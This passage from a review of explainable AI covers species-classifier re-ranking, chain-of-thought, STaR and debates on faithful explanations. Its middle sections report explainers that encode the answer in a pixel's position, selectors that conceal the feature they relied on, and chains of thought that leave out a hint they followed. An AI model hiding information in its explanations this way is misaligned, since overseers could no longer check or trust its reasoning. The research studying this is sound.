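| Birds, ResNet-50 pretrained on wildlife photographs | 85.83 | 87.72 | 88.59 |
| Birds, ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet | 62.81 | 71.92 | 74.59 |
| Cars, ResNet-18 | 86.17 | 85.70 | 88.27 |
| Dogs, ResNet-18 | 78.75 | 75.34 | 79.58 |
| Dogs, ResNet-34 | 82.58 | 80.82 | 83.62 |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 85.82 | 83.39 | 86.31 |

The gains were largest for weak bird classifiers, at up to 11.78 points, and smallest for dog classifiers, at 0.49 to 1.04 points. The best bird classifier gained 2.76 points. It ranked the correct species among its ten most likely for 98.64% of the photographs, so a perfect comparator would have added almost 13 points.

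The results for dogs are good evidence against letting the second look replace the first. For all three dog classifiers, using the comparator's scores alone made the answers worse. Suppose a classifier gives the correct breed 0.90 and a similar breed 0.05, but the comparator gives the correct breed 0.50 and the similar one 0.90. The comparator alone would return the wrong breed. PCNN multiplies the two scores, getting 0.45 for the correct breed and 0.045 for the other, so it returns the correct one. The comparator and the classifier each make some mistakes that the other can outweigh, though the table doesn't show how many mistakes they share.

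The comparator's own scores only weakly indicate its mistakes. On birds, its score averaged 0.99 when it correctly accepted the classifier's label and 0.92 when it wrongly accepted one.

A comparator can also work with a classifier that had no part in its training. Nguyen and colleagues took the comparator they had trained with the best bird classifier and paired it with five other classifiers. A ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 60.22% to 83.60%, and a vision transformer's from 82.40% to 88.45%, but NTS-Net, which already had 87.04%, gained only 0.1 points. For the ResNet-18, the comparator's scores alone did slightly better, at 84.38%, than those scores multiplied by the classifier's. The comparator had started from the features of a much better classifier, which probably explains most of the ResNet-18's gain. A second look from a stronger model will usually help, even if it doesn't involve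 comparing photographs.

Extra training may account for some of the other gains too. Nguyen and colleagues assume, often correctly, that the classifier's owner cannot easily retrain it, so they compare PCNN with the original classifier. They do not claim that comparing photographs works better than putting the same effort into building a better classifier.

PCNN is slow because it runs the comparator ten times for each photograph. On the same hardware, 1,000 photographs took 8.8 seconds with ResNet-50 alone and 64.6 seconds with PCNN, about seven times as long. Skipping every species to which the classifier gave a probability below 1% cut PCNN's time to 29 seconds and lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points. The 2022 methods are far slower, with EMD-Corr taking 32 minutes for 1,000 photographs and CHM-Corr almost two hours.

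PCNN was also more accurate than prototype networks that started from the same pretrained ResNet-50. ProtoPNet got 81.1% of the birds right, PIP-Net 82.0%, and ProtoKNN, the best of them, 87.0%. But the prototype networks explain more of the decision. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, they are meant to show how the comparisons produce a label, whereas PCNN's neighbours explain only the reordering. Each final score still combines the comparator's score with the classifier's confidence, which is unexplained. If the comparator gives all ten neighbours similar scores, the answer depends almost entirely on the classifier's confidence, and the photographs explain very little of the decision.

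### Multimodal models as comparators

Newer systems often keep the shortlist but replace the purpose-built comparator with a multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images. Geirhos and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash an ImageNet photograph, along with its 50 nearest neighbours and their labels, and asked it to label the photograph. It was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 83.5% for a vote among the neighbours and 69.6% for Gemini without neighbours. On sketches, the second look raised accuracy from 61.5% to 72.5%, while an ordinary classifier built on the same features got 59.3%. On artworks, it raised accuracy from 62.8% to 72.3%, but the ordinary classifier did better, at 74.4%.

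The multimodal model can help even when it is poor at the task on its own. In *Surely Large Multimodal Models (Don’t) Excel in Visual Species Recognition?*, Liu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained a specialist classifier on 16 photographs per species of birds, insects, weeds, molluscs and fungi. It averaged 59.2% accuracy across the five groups, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small multimodal model, averaged only 21.2% when asked to name the species. But when Qwen re-ranked the classifier's five most likely species, using example photographs of each and the classifier's confidence scores, average accuracy rose to 65.6%. As with PCNN, weaker classifiers gained more, by as much as 13.7 points. Better multimodal models also produced larger gains.

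As with the dog breeds, Liu and colleagues found that discarding the first opinion can hurt accuracy. With example photographs but no confidence scores, the multimodal model beat the specialist on birds and weeds but did worse on the other three groups, including molluscs, where it got 56.4% to the specialist's 63.6%. With the confidence scores, it came close to the specialist or beat it on every group. When asked to rank all five species instead of picking one, it beat the specialist on every group. This method is also slow, taking about eight hours on one graphics processor for 4,000 bird photographs.

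Several other systems make a shortlist and then compare the candidates on it. *Neural Catalog* (2025) describes a species recogniser that retrieves written passages about likely species. It re-ranks them by adding two scores, one for how well the passage fits the photograph and one for how closely the photograph resembles up to three pictures of the species. A multimodal model then answers from the best passages. In *ReCoG* (2026), a multimodal model takes two candidates at a time and decides which is closer to the new image. It does this for every pair, and the candidate with the most wins becomes the answer. This makes the contrast between similar candidates explicit, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, with ten candidates requiring 45.

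The most ambitious of these systems, *DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), also writes out its comparison. It gives a multimodal model a new photograph and 16 candidate species, with four photographs of each. The model describes how the new photograph resembles or differs from the candidates, then names one of them or reports that none fits. On a test with 10,000 species, DeepTaxon was right 60.07% of the time, compared with 34.64% for returning the species of the most similar photograph.

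Here too, the model had to be trained to compare candidates. The same multimodal model, given the same candidates but no special training, scored only 24.87%, so its second look made the answers less accurate than simply taking the nearest match. It also tended to do worse when it had more candidates and photographs to consider, whereas the trained version improved. DeepTaxon can never name a species that is missing from the shortlist, and its option to reject every candidate works unevenly. When the right answer was not in the database, it rejected all the candidates for 99.8% of car photographs but only 15.6% of butterflies.

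Wang and colleagues suggest that experts can verify an identification by reading which features the model compared. The training gives limited support for this. Wang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate comparisons written by another model, keeping only those that ended in the right decision. They then trained it on hard cases, with a reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0.1 for using the required format. Neither stage included a score for whether the written comparison described the photographs accurately.

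## The case for explaining in words

DeepTaxon writes out a comparison before it names a species. Language models now do something similar for almost any kind of question. The usual case for this is that a model gets more answers right when it works through a problem in writing, and that people can read what it wrote to see how it got there. On this view, the explanation is a by-product of written steps the model needed anyway. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) make both points in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A chain of thought lets a model split a problem into steps, and it gives people "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", which helps them look for the step that went wrong. They add that fully describing the computation behind an answer remains an open question.

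### Three ways to combine an answer with a reason

Wiegreffe and colleagues use this example question: "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The reason a person gave for "have fun" is that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time. A system could produce the answer and the reason in three ways:

- In a pipeline, one model reads the question and writes the reason. A second model receives only the reason and the answer choices, and picks an answer.
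- In explain-then-answer, a single model reads the question, writes the reason and then writes the answer. The question and the reason are both part of its input when it answers.
- In answer-then-explain, a single model writes "have fun" first and the reason afterwards.

Suppose someone replaces the reason with "Greasy food often upsets the stomach". The pipeline will probably choose "indigestion", because the reason is the only evidence its second model receives. A model that explains and then answers might also switch to "indigestion", but its input still includes the question, which favours "have fun". A model that answers and then explains will still answer "have fun".

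A reason written after the answer can still affect answers through training. Training a network to write reasons adjusts weights that it also uses to answer, so it may answer later questions differently. Even without training, asking for a reason changes the prompt, which can change the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) describes a test in which three models made choices about affordable housing. When the prompt asked for a choice and then an explanation, Gemma 3's choice matched the one it made without explaining 98.6% of the time, but Phi-4's matched only 79.4% of the time. When the explanation came first, Gemma's choices changed much more. The questions have no correct answer, so the test can't show whether reasons improve the choices they change.

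### The e-SNLI experiments

Much of the research on written reasons goes back to *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). It builds on SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts a sentence about an adult walking away empty-handed. Camburu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write a reason for each label. For this pair, the reason was that holding a stick means using one's hands.

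One hope for written reasons is that they are harder to fake than labels. In the SNLI dataset of sentence pairs, a second sentence containing "nobody" usually contradicts the first, so a network can often guess the label without reading the first sentence. A network given only the second sentence got 66 of the first 100 test labels right. A similar network trained to write reasons got only about 7 of 100 right.

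Camburu and colleagues then built an answer-then-explain network. One part converted the two sentences into features, a classifier chose a label from the features, and a text generator used the features and the label to write a reason. Training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = 0.6 × error in the label + 0.4 × error in the reason

Giving reasons hardly affected accuracy: this network got 83.96% of the labels right, compared with 84.01% for a network that gave none. But among the first 100 test pairs, it labelled 80 correctly, and only about 35% of its reasons for those 80 labels were correct. Two pipelines produced better reasons, with 49.8% and 64.27% correct, but their label accuracy fell to 81.59% and 81.71%. Camburu and colleagues concluded that a small loss of accuracy allows more trust that a correct label has the right reasons behind it. The comparison somewhat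 favours the pipelines, because Camburu and colleagues selected them for the quality of their reasons and the other network for the accuracy of its labels.

It is also unclear how much of the decision a pipeline exposes. The second model got 96.83% of the labels right from a reason alone, because a reason usually shows which label its writer had in mind. But as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, the first model must implicitly choose a label before it can write a reason for it. Most of the difficult work therefore happens in a step that nobody can read.

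The reasons were also less reliable than the answers on unfamiliar text. On MultiNLI, a similar collection with sentences from many other kinds of writing, the answer-then-explain network still got 57% of the labels right. But in a sample of 100 pairs, fewer than 2% of the reasons it gave for correct labels were correct, and most of its reasons were nonsense or off-topic.

Another test showed that learning to explain can change a network even when it gives the reason after its answer. Camburu and colleagues took the part of the network that converts sentences into features and used it, without further training, for ten other tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. It did significantly better than the version trained without reasons on four tasks and worse on one. Practice at generating text does not seem to explain the improvement, because a network that learned to reproduce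 the original sentences did worse than the version trained without reasons on six tasks and better on two.

Wiegreffe and colleagues later tested pipelines with T5, a more capable language model. They found that a reason often doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Given reasons written by people, the second model correctly answered 84.84% of three-choice questions like the hamburger one, and 90.42% when it also received the question. On five-choice questions, adding the question raised accuracy from 68.63% to 80.84%. With reasons from the pipeline's own first model, accuracy on the three-choice questions fell to 53.47%. A pipeline guarantees that the answer depends on the reason, but in these tests that guarantee came with much lower accuracy.

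### Chain of thought

Wei and colleagues got large gains from explain-then-answer without any training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, a few sentences of reasoning and the answer, and the model then wrote its own reasoning for a new question. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that answered directly said 27. With the worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and then that 3 + 6 = 9. Each written result becomes input for the next step, so once the model has written the 3, it only has to add 6.

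Writing out their reasoning before answering more than doubled the largest models' accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. It helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning itself was responsible for the gain. In one version, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no content. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both versions did about as well as answering without reasoning, so the gain seems to depend on writing meaningful steps before the answer.

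They then read the reasoning behind 50 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. The reasoning was correct for 48 of the correct answers, and the other two reached the right answer by chance. Of the wrong answers, 46% had nearly correct reasoning with a small mistake, such as a slip in arithmetic or a missing step. This supports the "window" claim for school maths, where a reader can redo each line, but supports it less for questions whose steps are hard to check.

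### Training on reasons that led to correct answers

Few datasets contain reasons written by people, and e-SNLI needed more than 6,000 crowdworkers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, let a model produce its own. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a few worked examples, then writes a reason and an answer for every question in a training set.
2. A program keeps the reasons that ended in the correct answer and discards the rest.
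3. For each question that the model got wrong, the program supplies the correct answer as a hint and has the model write a reason that leads to it. It then deletes the hint, as if the model had found the reason unaided.
4. The original model trains on all the reasons kept, and the improved model starts again at step 1.

The mathematics treats the reason as a hidden choice on the way to the answer:

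P(correct answer) = sum over all reasons of P(reason) × P(correct answer given that reason)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model responds to the hamburger question with a reason about friendship 60% of the time and a reason about food the other 40%. It then gives the correct answer, "have fun", 90% of the time after the friendship reason and 20% of the time after the food reason. Its chance of being right is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The filter keeps only the correct attempts, and 87% of those (0.54 out of 0.62) contain the friendship reason. If the retrained model writes the two reasons in these proportions and nothing else changes, its chance of being right rises to 0.81. Zelikman and colleagues show that this filtering and retraining approximates reinforcement learning, here meaning training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

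The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions, it got 72.5% right after STaR, compared with 60.0% after ordinary training on the answers alone. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, got 73.0% with ordinary training. On GSM8K, STaR raised accuracy from 5.8% to 10.7%. The hints in step 3 added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA but little on GSM8K.

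The filter checks only the answer. In the hamburger example, 13% of the reasons it keeps are about food, which is a poor reason for "have fun". With five choices, a model that guesses will be right about 20% of the time, whatever reason it writes. Zelikman and colleagues found cases where the model only restated the question and then said that the answer followed. They describe filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem. When they asked 20 people to rank reasons for correct answers, the raters tended to prefer STaR's reasons even to those written by people. This is evidence that the reasons are plausible, but Zelikman and colleagues do not take it to mean that the model reasons as well as a person.

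Later methods vary the loop. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes V-STaR, which also learns from failed attempts by training a verifier to judge solutions, and Quiet-STaR, which generates short reasons while predicting ordinary text. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) extends the idea from solutions to strategies for finding them. Reinforcement learning on the same principle contributed much to today's reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Such training may make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, which *EpiCaR* (2026) says often happens with STaR.

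### How much explaining helps

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics. Half of the prompts ended with the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." The request raised accuracy from 0.49 to 0.56, while the cost of each correct answer rose only from 2.8 to 3.1 cents. But the models explained themselves in 58% of their responses without the request, compared with 93% with it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of asking for an explanation, which could be smaller than the effect of giving one.

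Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much it matters that models can reason even when asked for a direct answer. They compared step-by-step reasoning with two kinds of direct answer. For the first, the prompt asked for only the final answer. For the second, they wrote the opening words of the answer and stopped the model a few words later, which left it no room to reason. On competition maths problems, step-by-step reasoning improved the results of Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, by 2.7 points over the requested answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. The model had written a longer answer to 79% of the problems despite the request. Only 4 of 20 published comparisons had prevented this, so other studies may also have underestimated what reasoning adds. The effect of reasoning is getting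 harder to study because users can no longer turn it off in the flagship models of three leading developers.

A model may not need much of its written reasoning to get the answer, though. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) raised a small Llama model's accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 69% with a chain of thought. They reached 85% by adjusting the model's internal numbers once before it answered, and it then wrote a tenth as much. This isn't a practical substitute for a chain of thought, since they needed the correct answer to each question to work out the adjustment.

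The benefit also varies by task and model. *WearableQA* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering added up to 27 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on questions about health data from wearable devices, but only 2 or 3 points on average for open-weight models. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) finds that it made little difference or hurt performance on tasks that mainly require seeing what is in a picture. Written reasoning may therefore help a model less with identifying a bird whose crown stripe it has failed to detect than with solving a maths problem.

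Explanations can also be quotations. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro label documents and quote the passages that supported each label. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| Task | No quotations | Quotations before the answer | Quotations after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing medical treatments | 80.9 | 88.8 | 87.0 |
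| Checking health claims | 73.3 | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| Checking scientific claims | 84.3 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 89.3 | 86.1 | 89.7 |
| Spotting personal attacks | 77.7 | 74.3 | 79.0 |

Quoting before answering helped with the first two tasks, which had the longest documents, and slightly reduced accuracy on the other three. Gemini also gained on the first two and changed little on the rest. For GPT-4, answering first was significantly better than quoting first on three tasks (health claims, scientific claims and reading comprehension), although Elbakian and Carton say in their introduction that the order does not matter. The gains from answering first cannot come from the quotations, since GPT-4 wrote them after its answers. They probably come from the prompt, which asked for evidence and included examples of it.

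*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared reasons from several sources on six tasks with four models, using six solved examples in each prompt. Reasons that a model had written for its own prompt were unreliable. Compared with giving no reasons, they lowered average accuracy on four of the tasks, including school maths (from 72.4% to 69.0%), but raised it on true-or-false logic from 67.1% to 87.7%. Reasons from another model, o3-mini, did better on most tasks. They raised accuracy at spotting sarcasm from 58.7% to 81.4%, but lowered it on the e-SNLI pairs from 72.4% to 60.8%, while reasons written by people left accuracy on those pairs about the same.

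The content of these reasons mattered to some extent. When Dhaini and colleagues replaced them with reasons from an unrelated task, accuracy fell by 7.5 points on average. The models still got many answers right, so they did not rely entirely on the reasons' content.

### Distractions and misleading cues

Having to set out its steps might help a model identify irrelevant parts of a problem. Akimitsu tested this by adding a red herring, a relevant-sounding passage with no bearing on the solution, to a second version of every economics problem. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12 points overall. Accuracy fell from 55.2% to 43.6% without a request for an explanation, and from 62.2% to 49.1% with one. Explaining made the models more accurate with or without the red herring, but did not detectably reduce the loss it caused.

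The red herring lowered the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the answer followed from the stated reasoning about as often as before (84.6% of the time, compared with 85.9%). A reader who checked only whether the answer followed would have missed most of the errors in reasoning.

An older approach removes the distraction before the model answers. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, studied pipelines that first select passages from a text and then answer from those passages alone. In one test, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable beer review. The pipeline did not select the word "horrible", so it still rated the beer's appearance as good, while a model that read the whole review got it wrong. With the most misleading additions, the pipelines often lost less than 10% of their performance, compared with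 11% to 27% for models that read the whole text. However, the result depended heavily on where the added sentence appeared and how it was worded. Training the selector on passages that people had marked did not reliably help, and pipelines trained this way lost 4 to 10 points more than those trained without the marked passages.

Training on reasons can also change how much a model relies on cues such as the word "nobody" in SNLI. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six small language models to give a label followed by a reason, then tested them on examples where such cues pointed to the wrong label. With little training data, the reasons often made the models more robust. With more data, they tended to make the models less robust, although larger models benefited more than smaller ones of the same type. These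 effects came from training, since a reason written after the label could not affect that label.

### Learning by Self-Explaining

STaR judges a reason by whether the answer that follows it is correct. Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, judge an explanation by whether another model can use it to do the task. They train a learner, which will give the final answers, together with a critic. In the version for handwritten digits, both are image networks, and the explanation is a heat map of the pixels that mattered to the learner. Training has four steps:

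1. The learner practises naming the digits in the ordinary way.
2. It produces a heat map for each of a set of pictures.
3. The critic receives only the heat maps and tries to name the digits.
4. Training adjusts the learner to reduce both its own errors and the critic's.

Steps 2 to 4 can repeat. If the learner correctly identifies a 7 but its heat map highlights a blank corner, the critic will probably fail, and the adjustment pushes the learner towards features that distinguish a 7. The critic is not used after training, so the explanations affect later answers only through the learner's weights.

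Another version of the scheme uses explanations in words. The learner answers a question about a photograph, then writes several possible reasons for its answer. A language model ranks the reasons, and the learner trains on the correct answer and the top-ranked reason. This raised accuracy from 85.05% to 85.73% in a single training run, but the gain is too small to prove much.

Results were better for some of the image classifiers. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 63.4% on chest X-rays and from 93.1% to 96.3% on ten bird species, but fell from 98.7% to 98.0% on digits with the full training set. The gains were larger on average with less training data, though the method seemed to do harm with only 30 bird pictures. The benefit disappeared when the critic guessed at random.

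The most striking gain came on pictures of digits with a decoy, a mark away from the digit that indicated the correct answer in training but not in the test. Test accuracy was 63.5% with ordinary training and 79.0% with Learning by Self-Explaining, though neither network had trained on pictures without the mark.

The method failed when the misleading cue was the colour of the digit itself. Stammer and colleagues gave the critic pictures in which colour no longer matched the digit, and added the same pictures to the ordinary network's training set. The ordinary network got 87.2% right, and the one trained with the critic got 46.0%. A heat map shows which pixels mattered but not whether they mattered because of their colour or their position, so a learner that relied on colour could produce much the same heat maps as one that relied on shape.

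## The case for treating the explanation as one more part to verify

STaR's filter and the critic in Learning by Self-Explaining can both let a bad explanation through. Sceptics conclude that an explanation that helps produce an answer is another part of the model, and that people have to test it like any other part. Their argument has four steps:

1. A trained network produces the explanation, or the scores behind it.
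2. A trained network can be wrong, and it can pass on information that people looking at the explanation do not see.
3. The system derives its answer from the explanation, so the two agree whether the answer is right or wrong. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the answer is right.
4. Anyone who wants to use the explanation to check the answer must test the explanation too.

If an explanation always supports the model's answer, its support is no evidence that the answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system names the right species for 80 of 100 photographs and always displays a picture that seems to support its answer. Seeing the picture leaves the chance that the answer is right at 80%, because the 20 wrong answers come with supporting pictures too. If a separate checker accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, an answer it accepts has a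 95% chance of being right, because 76 of the 80 accepted answers are right.

This logic has limits. Even if the user learns nothing from agreement between the explanation and the answer, the explanation's content may be informative, for instance if the bird in the supporting picture has a different crown. Some designs also allow the two to disagree, and these mismatches are useful warnings. PCNN can return a species that its comparator scored low, and a language model can reason towards one answer and then give another. But a concept bottleneck's answer always follows from its concept values, and some after-the-fact explanations also always agree with the answer, such as a sentence that a second network writes to justify the classifier's label.

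In these systems, a trained network produces the explanation. Experiments are needed to measure how often the explanation is wrong and how much it hides, but there is a proof that it can hide the answer itself.

### How an explanation can carry a hidden message

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied systems that jointly train a selector network, which picks out the important parts of an input, and a predictor network, which answers from those parts alone. One such system, L2X, named handwritten digits with 96% accuracy when the selector showed the predictor a single pixel. One pixel carries almost no information about a digit's shape. The selector had identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, so that one position might mean 3 and another 7.

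Jethani and colleagues prove that training can favour a selector that shows at most one input feature and encodes the answer in that choice. This is the selector's best strategy when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as labels, and the selector is penalised for each feature it shows.

A selector can also leave out something important without using a code. In one of their examples, a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Heart imaging is the best guide when troponin, a measure of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful when it is normal. The selector could show the predictor heart images for one patient and an X-ray for another without ever showing the troponin level that determined the choice.

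Text models have the same problem, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They imagine a reviewer who calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but its training also rewards it for highlighting the words people would highlight. It therefore predicts "negative" because of "Iran" and passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which also predicts "negative". This explanation is faithful by the usual standard, since the predictor received nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a system meant to select and then predict has in effect become "predict-select-predict", with the first prediction hidden.

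In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) make a related complaint about prototype networks. The network's measure of similarity may not match human judgment, so a visible resemblance can give people "a false sense of security".

To detect codes like the one in L2X, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator on randomly chosen pixels, so it learns what the pixels reveal about a digit but cannot learn the selector's code. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, state more generally that a check must be able to refute the explanation and must be one that the explainer could not have adapted to during training.

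### Reasons as further output

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) makes the most sweeping sceptical claim about language models. Sarkar points out that explanations in AI research usually draw on a model's weights, training data or internal workings, whereas a language model asked to explain its answer just runs again and predicts more text. If it has no access to the process that produced the answer, the new text cannot report that process. Asking for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt may improve the answer, but Sarkar argues that this does not ground the explanation in the process. Such explanations "are outputs like any other", and Sarkar calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

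Sarkar's main example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. Sarkar proposes that chatbots show users a warning that chatbots cannot explain their own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against the answer to encourage critical thinking. Sarkar still accepts explanations that rest on something separate from the model, such as links to web sources that a user can follow.

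The argument depends on whether the model has access to the process that produced its answer. The same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so the model may have some access, but only experiments can show whether it uses that access. The argument is also weaker for a chain of thought because the written steps feed back into the reasoning, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

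In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to treating chains of thought as explanations without further tests, though they consider them useful for communication and monitoring and do not want people to stop using them. For a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation, they require that its steps matter to the answer, that the answer depends on them, that they include every critical cause, and that the reasoning is sound. The last condition is odd, since a faithful report of bad reasoning would fail it, and they say it is not strictly required. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation, as did 14 of the 35 medical papers.

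One common test puts a hint in the prompt and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that written reasoning is a compressed account, so leaving out the hint may make it incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a fair point about definitions, but it doesn't help someone check an answer, because if the hint made the answer wrong, leaving it out hides the error whether the reasoning is called incomplete or unfaithful.

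Others ask why models should meet a standard that people often fail by rationalising. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields others can check a person's stated reasons against documents and other evidence. They add that researchers may inspect the inside of a model in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

### Keeping the explainer separate

One way to keep an explanation from steering the model's answer is to have the model answer first. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a design called predict-select-verify that works this way. The model answers from the full text, and a selector then looks for a passage that leads the model to the same answer when it reads only that passage. Because the selector cannot change the original answer, it cannot lower accuracy.

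Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, apply the same idea to prototypes. They leave a trained classifier unchanged and explain only its last step, which uses a list of weights for each species to turn the image features into a score. Their method splits each list into a few prototypes:

1. An algorithm finds patterns that recur in the features of the species' training photographs. With three patterns per species, they tend to correspond to the head, wing and belly.
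2. It scales the patterns so that their sum is as close as possible to the classifier's weights.
3. It divides the remainder among the patterns, trying to keep the areas that each one highlights in the photographs much the same.

The finished prototypes add up exactly to the original weights. A species' score is therefore the sum of its prototypes' scores, and every prediction stays the same.

Twin systems separate prediction and explanation further. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, define a twin system as a neural network that makes predictions and a separate module, usually a nearest-neighbour search, that explains those predictions with examples from the same dataset. For instance, a network might estimate the price of a house, and its twin would show similar houses with known prices. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks*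 (2019) excludes systems in which the example-finding module makes the prediction, so EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr would not qualify as twin systems.

The twin has to measure similarity as the network does, so it uses the network's weights. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a version that multiplies each feature by its weight for the predicted class. Suppose a sparrow photograph scores 3 on a feature for crown stripes and 5 on one for background leaves, and the weights for the predicted species are 2 and 0.1. The products are 6 and 0.5, so the search will tend to rank photographs with similar crown stripes above those with similar background leaves.

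### How a separate explainer can misdescribe the model

A separate explainer cannot make the answer worse, but it may give a wrong account of it, which is Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations. In the film review, a predict-select-verify system could highlight "disappointed" and confirm that this word alone also leads to "negative", even if the model had relied on "Iran" when it read the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg promise only that the highlighted words support the decision, not that they include everything that led to it.

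Tan and colleagues' part scores add up exactly to the model's score, but the names of the parts may mislead. Suppose a species scores 10, and the scaled patterns for head, wing and belly account for 2, 1 and 1. The method divides the other 6 among them, so the display might credit the head with 4 and the wing and belly with 3 each. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 and three patterns per class, adding the remainder raised accuracy from 16.4% with the initial patterns to 75.1%. In the method's favour, 62.3% of the finished bird prototypes consistently marked the same body part in different photographs, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier prototype network on the same ResNet-34. But the explanation covers only the last step, so it does not show how the network computed the features.

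Keane and Kenny leave open how best to extract the network's weights for a twin system. In their example, a network reads a handwritten 6 as a 0, and its twin retrieves training images labelled 0 that look like sixes, which suggests where the mistake came from. Anyone who can read digits will notice the error. Keeping the twin separate stops its explanation from influencing the network's answer, but the explanation still depends on that answer because the twin searches for examples that the network puts in the predicted class. If the network confused two similar sparrows, the twin would tend to retrieve examples that support the wrong label.

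Šekrst and Geld describe a similar weakness in natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026. One network describes a language model's internal state in English, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the better the description scores. Suppose a description says both that the state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the state, so the description could score just as well if the second were false. The method's designers recommend confirming such descriptions by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that there may be no other way to confirm descriptions of hidden aims or deception, which the method is meant to detect.

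### Explanations that let people check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld think much of this debate is irrelevant to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. Their 2023 paper, *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that an explanation helps with that decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. By "helps" they mean that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

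Their main example is a maze. An AI says there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. Finding a route may take a long time, but a person can quickly follow the drawn one with a finger, and if it crosses a wall, they know not to rely on it. It does not matter how the AI found the route, or whether it decided that one existed before drawing it. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be enough to check an answer, while a faithful one, such as a printout of all the weights in a large linear model, can be useless.

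This shows a gap in the sceptics' fourth step. The person has to check the drawn route, but not whether it reflects the AI's reasoning. But few tasks are like mazes. If a model predicts that a prisoner will be arrested again and lists the factors it relied on, nobody can verify the prediction from the list. Fok and Weld add that a model can give a credible reason for a wrong answer. And if the reason is clearly bad, the answer may still be right, so the person has to solve the problem from scratch.

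Even in a maze, the explanation has to fit the question. A line that crosses a wall does not prove that there is no other route. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect the shortest routes to all three to help, but not the shortest route to only one. Naming a bird from a shortlist is similar. A picture of a clay-colored sparrow that resembles the new photograph is weak evidence if a Brewer's sparrow might resemble it just as much, so a viewer needs to see pictures of both and know which differences matter.

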